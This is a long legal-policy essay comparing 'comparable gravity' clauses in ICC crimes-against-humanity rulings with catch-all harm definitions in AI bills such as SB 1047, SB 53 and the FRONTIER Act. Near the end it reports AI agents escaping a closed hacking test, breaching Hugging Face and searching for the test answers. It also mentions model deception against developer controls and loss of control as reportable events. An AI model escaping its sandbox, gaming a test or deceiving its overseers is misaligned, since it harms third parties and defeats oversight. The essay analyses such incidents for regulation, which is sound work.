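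The tribunal convicted two of the six men of inhumane acts, along with murder and persecution. In later cases it judged gravity case by case. Drawing on that case law, the Case Matrix Network lists three kinds of evidence that bear on gravity: the nature of the act, its context, and personal circumstances such as the victim's age, sex and health. A prosecutor can use this list to prepare a case, but it doesn't set a minimum level of suffering.

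### One sentence on forced nudity

In October 2002, soldiers led by the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba crossed into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The ICC's prosecutor accused them of murder, rape, torture and pillage. He also alleged that they had ordered people to undress in public in order to humiliate them, and charged this under the sexual-violence clause.

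In the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecutor's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2008), three judges rejected that charge. They noted that the clause requires gravity comparable to that of the other crimes in the same item, and stated without giving reasons that the alleged facts did not reach it. They didn't identify which listed crime they used for comparison, or discuss who the victims were, how long the soldiers kept them undressed or what happened to them afterward.

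The ICC's failure to give reasons is hard to excuse, because an earlier ruling had gone the other way. In 1998, the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor, partly over incidents in which women were stripped in public, which it treated as sexual violence and as an inhumane act. The Rwandan tribunal's list had no "comparable gravity" requirement. The ICC could have distinguished the case on that basis, but it didn't mention the difference when it rejected the charge.

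The judges may have been concerned with which label fit the conduct. Earlier in the decision, they had criticized the prosecutor for presenting the same facts under several headings. He had also charged the forced nudity as a war crime, and they answered that it could count as an "outrage upon personal dignity", a separate war crime that they had already accepted, so they didn't treat it as lawful. But a war crime, unlike a crime against humanity, requires an armed conflict. If a government's police did the same thing to thousands of protesters in peacetime, the war crime would not apply, and this decision would make it harder to use the sexual-violence clause.

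Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *Sexual Violence (Un)Defined* criticizes the treaty for neither defining sexual violence nor giving examples of acts that the clause might cover. *Reflection*, a chapter on the court's Central African cases, goes further and introduces an alternative judgment on forced nudity by David Eichert, written as if he had been one of the judges. The real judges can fairly defend their result under Article 22, since an accused person should benefit from doubt about gravity, but they still should have explained the comparison. Without an explanation, soldiers and prosecutors could learn from the decision only that this allegation had failed.

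Another problem is that the five listed crimes are so grave that almost any other sexual abuse looks minor beside them. If judges compare every unlisted act with rape, the clause will cover very little.

### Forcible circumcision, witnessed killings and burned homes

The next important decision concerned Kenya, where violence followed the disputed election of December 2007. Members of the Mungiki, a criminal organization, attacked people in Nakuru and Naivasha who they believed were opposition supporters. They forcibly circumcised ethnic Luo men, some with machetes and broken bottles, and amputated some men's penises. The prosecutor accused two powerful Kenyans, Francis Muthaura and Uhuru Kenyatta, of organizing the attacks. He charged these mutilations under the sexual-violence clause and argued that the attackers had meant to destroy the men's masculinity.

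The injuries were clearly grave, but ICC (2012) rejected the charge of sexual violence because it did not consider the acts sexual. It held that violence against a sexual organ isn't always sexual violence, and that the evidence suggested the motives were ethnic prejudice and a wish to show that one group's culture was superior.

This reasoning seems weak, because an attacker's motive is different from the nature of the act. In the same decision, the judges accepted the rape charges, citing evidence that included the rape of a Luo woman whose attackers had repeated a slogan of the president's party. The attackers' political motive didn't make the rape any less sexual. A defender could say that the Elements define rape by the physical act but nothing defines "sexual nature", so the judges had to look for evidence of it somewhere. Even so, they could have considered which part of the body the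 attackers chose and what its loss means to a man.

Alternatively, the attacks may have been gender-based but not sexual. Lubaale (2026) explains in *Gender Based Crimes In International Law* that gender covers roles and norms as well as biological sex, and that gender-based crimes can target people for their gender identity or expression. The prosecutor's argument about masculinity fits that category well, but the sexual-violence clause doesn't mention gender-based crimes.

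The judges then considered the mutilations under the inhumane-acts clause. They set two limits on it. Prosecutors can't use it for conduct that they could charge as a more specific crime, and judges must interpret it "conservatively". The prosecutor relied on several types of harm, and the judges treated them differently:

| Harm | What the judges found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutilation and other severe injuries | Great suffering, similar in character to the listed crimes | Accepted |
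| Seeing relatives killed and mutilated | Serious mental suffering, comparable in nature and gravity | Accepted |
| Destruction of homes and businesses | No evidence of the type or intensity of mental suffering | Refused |

For the second type, the judges had accounts of particular people. One witness had met a boy at a police station who sat rigid, never laughed, and said that attackers had cut off his father's head. Another described a small boy who stopped speaking after a mob killed his father in front of him. For the third type, the judges accepted that the attackers had destroyed homes and shops, but the prosecutor had offered no evidence of how losing them had affected the owners' mental health.

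The judges left open the possibility that losing a home could be grave enough, but they required evidence of its effect on people. Under SB 1047's list, by contrast, enough property damage could count even if nobody suffered much.

The prosecutor dropped the charges before trial, against Muthaura in 2013 and against Kenyatta, by then Kenya's president, in 2014. The decision therefore shows only what judges thought was enough to send a case to trial.

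### Forced marriage

The fullest test of the inhumane-acts clause was the case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a Ugandan rebel group. The LRA abducted women and girls and forced them to live as its fighters' "wives". The treaty lists rape, enslavement and sexual slavery, but not forced marriage.

Other judges had disagreed about whether forced marriage needed a category of its own. At the Special Court for Sierra Leone, most of the trial judges in one case treated it as a sexual crime and saw no gap in the law that required the inhumane-acts category. The appeals judges overruled them in 2008. In a later case, trial judges at the same court called "forced marriage" a misnomer and preferred "conjugal slavery". ICC prosecutors had charged such conduct as sexual slavery in an earlier case from Congo.

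To use the inhumane-acts clause after the Kenyan decision, the prosecutor had to show that forced marriage was similar to the listed crimes but not so similar that one of them already covered it. SB 1047's comparable-severity clause raises the same difficulty.

The trial judges convicted Ongwen in February 2021. AfricanLII (2021) quotes Judge Bertram Schmitt as explaining that the conduct behind forced marriage is "not fully captured" by crimes such as sexual slavery or rape. In their judgment, the judges noted, for example, that a person can impose a marriage without exercising the powers of ownership that slavery requires.

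Ongwen's lawyers raised 90 grounds of appeal against his convictions, several of them concerning forced marriage, according to the summary the court published with its judgment (ICC, 2022). They argued that forced marriage wasn't a crime under the treaty and that sexual slavery already covered it. A case note in the *Bratislava Law Review*, *ICC* (2023), adds that they accused the court of stretching its jurisdiction and applying new law to old conduct. They also argued that the unions were not marriages, because the parents had not consented as Acholi custom requires.

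One group of scholars who advised the court argued in Opinio Juris' *Symposium in Pursuit of Intersectional Justice at the International Criminal Court* (2022) that forced marriage matches the listed crimes in nature and gravity but is a different course of conduct, with two types of harm. It takes away the victim's "relational autonomy", meaning her freedom to decide whether and whom to marry, and can leave her an outcast. It also brings a cluster of other violations of her rights.

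In December 2022, the appeals judges unanimously upheld Ongwen's convictions. Kenny (2024), in *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*, summarizes their reasoning in terms very close to the scholars'. The core of forced marriage is the imposition of a conjugal union, which doesn't have to be formal, so Acholi custom made no difference. The resulting harms are similar to those of other crimes against humanity, but those crimes don't fully capture them. A majority also upheld Ongwen's 25-year sentence for all his crimes.

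The appeals judges rejected the legality objection because they found the inhumane-acts category consistent with human rights law. This answer is somewhat incomplete, because human rights law can show that forced marriage was wrong, but Ongwen's lawyers were asking whether he could have known that it was this particular crime. Baines, de Brouwer and colleagues (2021), another group of scholars advising the court, replied that forced marriage was not a "new" crime, since courts had recognized it before. But the charges covered 2002 to 2005, and the Sierra Leone court's leading appeal rulings date from 2008 and 2009, too late to have given him notice.

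A better answer is that the inhumane-acts clause was already in force, and Ongwen could tell without legal advice that abducting girls and keeping them by force was a crime. At most, he lacked notice that it would be called forced marriage. This answer works well for forced marriage because other serious crimes nearly always accompany it, but it would be weak for an unlisted act that no law had clearly prohibited in any form, which is the situation an AI developer would worry about most.

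Maloney, O'Brien and Oosterveld argue that the case has settled both the classification of forced marriage and the question of legality. All three had signed the brief by Baines and colleagues, so they were not neutral, but later events support them. In November 2025, ICC judges confirmed charges against LRA leader Joseph Kony that again included forced marriage. Commanders now have clear notice about that act, but this took about 15 years of litigation and gives little guidance about the next unlisted act.

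### Comparing gravity without a number

In the decisions that gave reasons, judges mostly assessed gravity by what the act did to each victim. They asked which right or interest it violated, how badly the victim suffered, and whether a listed crime caused similar suffering. None set a minimum number of victims for either of the ICC's clauses. They didn't need one, because Article 7 deals with scale separately by requiring a widespread or systematic attack.

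SB 1047 had no separate requirement for scale, so its comparable-severity clause would have had to cover both scale and individual suffering. This matters most for harms that are small for each person but affect millions. Under the approach in *Ongwen*, a mildly upsetting message wouldn't become an inhumane act just because a model sent it to ten million people. Under SB 1047, a court might have compared the total distress with the harm from a cyberattack. The *Kupreškić* judges came closer to combining the two, since they considered large scale when deciding whether an act was as serious as the listed crimes.

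Judges can apply the inhumane-acts clause to harms that look very unlike the listed crimes. In 2024, the ICC issued warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, and classified the strikes as inhumane acts as well as war crimes. This is probably the closest the clause has come to covering a harm on SB 1047's list, which includes attacks on critical infrastructure as a separate item. But the warrants are secret, and the court didn't explain in its public announcements how the judges compared a power failure with murder or torture.

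The Kenyan decision gives the most practical guidance for a state that wants to cover AI harms that have no obvious numerical measure. The state could require evidence of what a harm did to identifiable people, such as injuries, lasting psychological damage or the loss of a parent, and have the court compare those effects with those of a listed harm. This test would suit deepfake abuse or psychological harm from chatbots better than a dollar threshold would. It would help much less with a manipulated election, where the damage may be very serious even though no individual voter can show suffering.

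## AI laws and bills that leave the clause out

In 2025, California's legislature dropped SB 1047's catch-all clause instead of revising it. Its new frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only the types of harm it lists. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that have enacted laws on frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. New York copied California's definition of harm nearly word for word, and a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 started from the same text.

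Drafters have tried other ways to deal with harms that a closed list might miss. Some texts let officials revise parts of the law later, and some require companies to report warning signs before anyone is hurt. One federal bill lists broad dangers without any figures.

### Versions of one closed list

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by both size and type, and the wording of each type matters because the list has no catch-all clause. In the enacted text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the only crimes by an unsupervised model that count, apart from cyberattacks, are murder, assault, extortion and theft. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen software could count toward the $1 billion damage threshold. SB 53 excludes lost equity value, so a fall in share prices could not count.

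The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act with a definition that differs from California's in little more than punctuation. The law is more predictable as a result, since developers have to interpret the words only once and a ruling in one state would probably influence courts in the other, but both definitions leave out the same harms.

As introduced in the U.S. House by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of California's definition but changes the item on weapons. It replaces California's test of whether a model gave "expert-level" help with a test of whether the help was publicly available. Walking a beginner through simple but unpublished steps might therefore count under the House bill but not under California's law.

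The House bill also adds "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on the list, so it could cover a model that writes malicious code for hackers who direct an attack themselves. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out that case unless the model also evades someone's control.

Drafters usually fix a closed list by adding an item, but the new item can be unclear too. The bill's 22 definitions don't include "cyber weapon". Read alone, the phrase might cover any malicious program. Under *noscitur a sociis*, the rule that a word takes its meaning from its neighbors, it might cover only software that can do as much damage as a nerve agent. The requirement of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage makes this dispute less important.

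Numerical thresholds cause much less trouble than catch-all clauses. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", but the bill requires more than 50. A disaster that killed exactly 50 people and injured nobody would meet the summary's threshold but not the bill's, a discrepancy that a court could easily resolve.

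### How California's list shrank

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 in July 2025 and again in September, just before it passed. The two analyses show how much the list changed in two months:

| | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and New York | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
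| Harms that count together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident | One incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same | Help, not publicly available, with any of those or a cyber weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight | Same as enacted |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Same as enacted |
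| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Same | Same |

The legislature widened the definition by halving the casualty figure but narrowed most of its other parts. Arson, for example, is a serious felony in California but isn't one of the crimes in the enacted text. If a model acting within its developer's control set fire to an empty warehouse district and caused $1 billion of damage, the fire would have met the July definition but would probably not meet the final one.

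The change from "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "incident" may matter more. A fraud that takes $100 from each of 12 million people over a year, or $1.2 billion in total, is plainly a scheme, but a developer could argue that it is 12 million separate incidents.

A catch-all clause would have made each of these cuts matter less, because the attorney general could have argued that the warehouse fire was as severe as a listed harm. But a developer would have had a decent reply, because when a legislature deletes a type of harm during negotiations, a court may infer that it didn't want to cover that harm and may refuse to let a general clause restore it.

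The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection didn't explain in its summaries why SB 53 has no catch-all clause. In September, the committee listed 13 changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but removing such a clause was not among them. The July draft already lacked one. The committee called the bill narrower than SB 1047 in July and "much narrower" in September.

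The July draft used computing power to decide which companies counted as large developers, but it would have let the attorney general change that definition. The attorney general would have had to consider several factors, including whether companies could tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law would apply to them, how simple that judgment would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. These factors concerned companies rather than harms, but SB 1047's clause would have done badly on all three. Drafters who wanted such clear rules about which companies to cover probably didn't want an open-ended item in the definition of harm. The trade associations that wanted more bright-line rules would also have objected to one.

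### What the clause would have cost in a disclosure law

A catch-all clause would have posed less danger to developers in SB 53 than in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have banned risky releases, so a company that misread the clause could have lost its main product. SB 53 has no such ban. It mostly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and according to the committee it doesn't prescribe a particular standard for doing so.

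If SB 53 had covered other risks of comparable severity and a developer had wrongly decided that election manipulation wasn't one of them, its published framework would have left that risk out. The maximum penalty is $1 million, and the law's ban on misleading statements already exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A legislature could have gone further and let each developer state which unlisted risks it considered comparable, so the public would have learned what the companies were worried about.

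SB 53 also uses the definition of catastrophic risk in its incident-reporting rules, where a vague item would have caused more difficulty. Developers have 15 days to report certain incidents, and some of these depend on the definition. But the closed list gives employees less protection. SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. An employee who reasonably feared an equally serious danger that isn't on the list would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations of the law, so it is little help if the developer's conduct is legal.

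So the clause would have been easier to defend in SB 53 than in the bill that included it. The best argument against including it there is that outsiders should be able to compare the documents a disclosure rule produces, which is hard if each company decides for itself which harms to discuss.

### Letting officials revise the law

A legislature can also close the list and plan to update it. All three texts have some procedure for this, but most of the procedures concern which companies and models the law covers, not which harms:

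| Text | What officials may revisit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | "Large developer" | Attorney general makes binding regulations |
| SB 53 as enacted | "Frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Department of Technology sends yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Any part of the act | An office in the Department of Financial Services includes recommendations in a yearly report |
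| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Computing, revenue and spending thresholds | Under Secretary of Commerce may raise them by regulation |

California's first set of recommendations is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider recent evidence and developments relevant to the law's purposes, but its recommendations are about the three terms in the table. An official could still mention a missing type of harm in passing. But after a new kind of disaster, the procedure would lead the department to review which companies the law covers, even though the problem might be that the law leaves out that type of harm.

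New York's procedure is better on this point because somebody has the job of recommending changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. The state's yearly reports, which start in 2028, can include these recommendations and any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The legislature still has to act on a recommendation.

The House bill gives the Under Secretary binding power to raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but not to lower them. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds.

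The regulator also couldn't easily extend the list of harms by other means. It would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year, but the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risks". A rule about unlisted harms would be open to the objection that succeeded against the Sentencing Commission in *Rutherford*, where the Supreme Court held that the Commission couldn't allow a reason for early release that the statute excluded.

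Congress or a state legislature can always add an item by amending the law. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which it calls fast for Congress on any subject. But the bill had only been introduced, and by December Trahan had released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

A closed list also reduces the evidence available for revising it. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed. If a model causes a severe harm of an unlisted type, the developer may have no duty to report it, so the harm may never appear in the summary that could have persuaded lawmakers to add it. In compassionate release, by contrast, the Sentencing Commission learned from judges' decisions what its list had missed.

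### What assessors may leave off the scale

The FRONTIER Act's closed list would also apply when government-licensed private assessors judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both.

The bill thus restricts the risks to a short list, but not the benefits. If an assessor expects a model to produce $1 billion of benefits a year and $200 million of harm from listed risks, the model passes easily. If the assessor also expects $2 billion of harm from an unlisted risk, the model still seems to pass on the bill's wording, even though it would do $1.2 billion more harm than good.

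An assessor could try to avoid this result by subtracting the unlisted harm from the benefits, since the bill doesn't define "anticipated benefits". But a developer that failed an assessment for this reason could reasonably complain that the assessor had counted a harm that Congress left out.

The bill requires assessors to explain how their methods will keep pace with changes in the technology, and they can lose their licenses if those methods become obsolete. But they could use new tests only to look for the same few kinds of disaster.

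### Reporting warning signs

A law can partly avoid the problem of unlisted harms by requiring companies to report certain events whatever harm might follow. For example, a company whose model weights are stolen may not know whether the thief wants to attack a power grid, commit fraud or sell the weights. If every theft is reportable, the company doesn't have to predict the harm to know that it must report.

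SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a "critical safety incident" by four types of event. In SB 53's July draft, two of the four required no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls. The enacted law counts unauthorized access only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so deception is the only type that still requires no harm, and it must materially increase catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has three such types, because it makes any unauthorized access to the weights and any loss of control reportable.

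A test based on loss of control is probably the most useful of the alternatives for harms that nobody has foreseen, and it is fairly predictable. A developer may find it difficult to decide whether it has "lost control" of a model, but it is at least judging something that happened inside its own systems, rather than imagining a disaster and comparing it with a nerve-gas attack.

Event-based reporting can't replace a broad definition of harm, though. A company can deliberately release a model that works as designed, and millions of customers can use it in ways that together do serious damage, without any of the three harmless events occurring. The regulator may hear nothing until the damage is obvious to everyone.

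### Broad dangers without figures

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, takes nearly the opposite approach to SB 53. It would set up a testing program to give Congress evidence for future regulation, and it would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to begin testing how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".

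Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* summarizes what that term covers:

- loss-of-control scenarios;
- weaponization by foreign adversaries;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming behavior";
- serious erosions of civil liberties and competition.

No item in this summary specifies a number of deaths or a dollar amount. A threat to critical infrastructure could mean anything from a ten-minute outage at one substation to a week without power across several states, and scheming need not hurt anyone. The items on civil liberties and competition cover dangers that SB 53 largely leaves out, including some that are hard to measure in deaths or property damage.

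The lack of figures matters little as long as the list mainly tells a government department what to test for. If officials read "serious erosions" too broadly, they waste some effort on testing. But the list would be a poor basis for penalties, because a judge would have to decide how much lost competition is "serious" with nothing in the list to compare it with. SB 1047's clause would at least have required a court to compare an unlisted harm with mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

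Broad headings like these five make gaps less common, but a severe harm can still fall outside all of them. Psychological harm to chatbot users, for instance, doesn't clearly belong under any.

Legislators can also handle a harm in a separate part of a law. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took their bill, included a disclosure requirement for AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. With a separate provision, nobody has to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as 51 deaths, and lawmakers can choose a duty that suits the problem. This approach works only for harms that someone has anticipated, and a separate provision can easily be dropped from a later bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as only the draft's core on frontier oversight, which suggests that the layoff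 requirement was left out.

### Powers to stop a model

The definition of harm matters much more when it decides whether the government can block a model. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

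This list is shorter than California's. It mentions biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and it seems to omit crimes such as theft and extortion. The draft requires evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk", which makes it especially clear that unlisted risks don't count.

There is a reasonable argument for a closed list here. An order to withdraw a model can cost its developer billions of dollars, and a government with an open-ended power could use it against a company it disliked. But officials with strong evidence of an imminent disaster of an unlisted type would have to find another law or wait for Congress. To limit abuse while still covering unlisted disasters, a legislature could allow a short emergency order on broad grounds and require a court to approve any extension.

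*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer federal proposals that would also let the government block dangerous models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

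The SAFE AI Act has two features that rely less on a list of harms. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models. Such a limit restrains every danger from rapid progress, including dangers nobody has named. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. On that description, liability depends on how the harm came about, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that it was catastrophic.

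The power to block a model is harder to separate from a judgment about harm. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a politician's description and may not be a legal test. If Congress used those words, they would resemble the "serious potential risk" in *Johnson*, although officials would apply them to an actual model rather than an imagined crime.

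The SAFE AI Act would also have the government set safety standards that models must meet. Developers can learn from standards in advance which dangers the regulator cares about, and the regulator can add to them without waiting for Congress. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, while the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Developers could therefore spend more than a year under the broadest power in the bill before they had the standards that might clarify it.

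### When a wider definition protects the developer

In every law so far, a broader definition of harm would have given developers more duties or the government more power. In a law that limits liability, a broader definition instead protects developers. Illinois's SB 3444, for example, would limit developers' liability for certain severe harms, so defining those harms more broadly would let developers defeat more lawsuits.

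A simplified law might block lawsuits over any AI disaster with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, provided that the developer has published a safety plan. If a model's deepfakes ruined the lives of thousands of people, the victims could still sue, because their suffering doesn't fit either figure. If the law also covered "other grave harms of comparable severity", the developer could argue that the harm was grave enough to block their lawsuits.

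Both sides would then have to switch arguments. The developer would cite *Zebley* to argue that "comparable severity" depends only on the degree of harm, whatever its type. The victims would cite *Begay* and ask the court to limit the clause to harms like the listed ones. The victims would probably have the advantage, because American courts often read narrowly any law that takes away a right to sue.

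Even the figures would create strange incentives. A company whose model had killed 48 people would be better off in court if it had killed 51. A comparable-severity clause would let the company argue that 48 deaths were close enough.

A similar reversal can happen when federal law overrides state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, and the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress overrode state rules on "catastrophic risk" and defined that term with a catch-all clause, the clause would cancel more state rules, even where the federal law put nothing in their place. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare avoid this problem because they leave stronger state laws in force.

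A legislature that wants a catch-all clause in a law with both safety duties and a liability limit can apply the clause only to the duties. The law would then need two defined terms instead of one, but that is a small drawback compared with letting a clause meant to protect the public be used against people a model has harmed.

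## Five AI harms tested under each reading of the clause

To decide whether an unlisted harm is "of comparable severity", a court may need to compare deaths with money. US agencies already do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Their figures can be used to check how well the thresholds in AI laws match one another. They also help with some of the five harms below, one real and four invented, but are almost no help with a manipulated election.

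### How many deaths equal $500 million?

Agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

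The department values an injury as a fraction of a death. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the department's truck and bus safety agency, uses 0.105 for a serious injury, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. A serious injury therefore comes to about $1.5 million and a critical one to about $8.4 million.

| Amount | Equivalent at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 35 deaths, or 335 serious injuries |
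| $1 billion | 70 deaths, or 671 serious injuries |
| 50 deaths | $710 million |
| 50 serious injuries | $75 million |

On these values, SB 53's minimum of 51 deaths comes to $724 million and its minimum of 51 serious injuries to $76 million. Its highest threshold, $1 billion of property damage, is therefore about 13 times its lowest. Even if all 51 injuries were critical, they would come to $429 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Safe Streets and Roads for All Implementation Grant Project Area Crash Data* (2026) uses a similar ratio of serious injuries to deaths for the department's road-safety grants. It counts one death as 10.5 incapacitating injuries, which would make 51 such injuries equal to about five deaths.

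This mismatch doesn't matter in a closed list, because a harm only has to pass one of the thresholds. But under a comparable-severity clause, a court has to compare the thresholds, and they give it a range of severity instead of a single level. SB 1047's range is even less certain than SB 53's. Its $500 million threshold equals 35 deaths, but "mass casualties" could start at 10 deaths ($142 million) or at 100 ($1.4 billion).

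The range would also change over time. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with consumer prices, while the department raises its value of a life with both prices and real earnings. If prices rose by 30 percent and real earnings by 10 percent, SB 1047's threshold would become $650 million and the value of a life about $20.3 million, so the threshold would equal 32 deaths instead of 35. SB 53's definition has no inflation adjustment, so the number of deaths equal to its $1 billion would fall faster.

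### Objections to pricing lives

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) warns that its number measures the value of reducing risk, not the value of life as such, and is unsuitable for large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not pay $5 million to avoid a one in two chance, because almost nobody has $5 million. This is less of a problem for a developer assessing a small risk before a release than for a court looking back at 40 deaths.

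The figure comes from studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The department applies it to every kind of risk, which is sensible for roads and railways. But people may dread a nerve-gas attack much more than a workplace accident that kills as many people, and a court that used the figure would be assuming that they don't.

The value is also uncertain. In 2016, when the main figure was $9.6 million, the department told analysts to try $5.4 million and $13.4 million as well. The same proportions today would give roughly $8 million and $20 million, so $500 million could equal 25 to 63 deaths, and $1 billion could equal 50 to 125. At $20 million per death, SB 53's figures for deaths and dollars match almost exactly, probably by coincidence. A court would want a threshold from these values, but the guidance says they "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable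 from unjustifiable actions".

A judge could also refuse to convert deaths into dollars, because burning down $500 million of empty warehouses is not as grave as killing 35 people. That moral view is reasonable, but it leaves no way to compare the two kinds of harm the clause lists. The conversion seems useful mainly as a rough check. It shows that three deaths are far below $500 million and that 3,000 are far above it, but it can't settle a case with 30 deaths.

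### The harms and the answers

The first harm happened in July 2026. The other four are invented, and their details matter because small changes would alter some answers.

1. OpenAI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
2. Several investment firms let agents built on one model trade without supervision. The agents react to one another and sell heavily one afternoon, and investors lose $2 billion. Nobody commits a crime.
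3. A model that maintains software for a region's hospitals and emergency-call centers installs a faulty update. The systems fail for a week and 40 people die. A careful engineer could have made the same mistake.
4. Political operatives secretly use a model to run thousands of fake accounts and forge recordings before an election for governor. Their candidate narrowly wins. There is no violence.
5. Over a year, 100 people die after separate conversations with the same chatbot. Some were in crisis and the chatbot encouraged them to end their lives, while others followed dangerously wrong medical advice.

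For all five harms, we assume that the model is large enough for both SB 1047 and SB 53 to apply and that it contributed enough to the harm, so the only question is whether the harm itself meets the definition. In the table, "probably" and "either way" mark answers on which reasonable judges could differ.

| Harm | SB 1047, items (A) to (C) | Clause (D), degree alone | Clause (D), kind and degree | SB 53 |
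|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hugging Face breach | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Trading losses | No | Probably no | No | No |
| 3. Hospital and emergency-call failure | No | Yes | Either way | No |
| 4. Election manipulation | No | Either way | Probably no | No |
| 5. Chatbot deaths | Probably no | Either way | Probably no | No |

### The Hugging Face breach

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models. The company had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment, and the agents escaped and searched for the answers to the test.

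The breach was the right type of harm for both laws, since it was a cyberattack that no person directed and the agents had evaded their developer's control, but it was far too small to qualify under either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The largest figure connected with the breach is the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to provide so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defenses (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). That figure is a request, not an estimate of damage, and is a fifth of SB 1047's threshold.

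Covering a larger breach wouldn't have required the comparable-severity clause either. If the same agents had done $600 million of damage, item (C) on autonomous crime would have covered it, and SB 53 would also have covered damage above $1 billion.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may well be right, though the bill would have covered it through its reporting rule rather than its definition of critical harm. That rule applied only to events that increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach merely revealed an existing risk. The state would have answered that agents with access to another company's systems are more dangerous than agents in a closed test, at least until somebody stops them. The state's argument seems better, and it relies on the listed harm of cyberattacks,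 not on clause (D).

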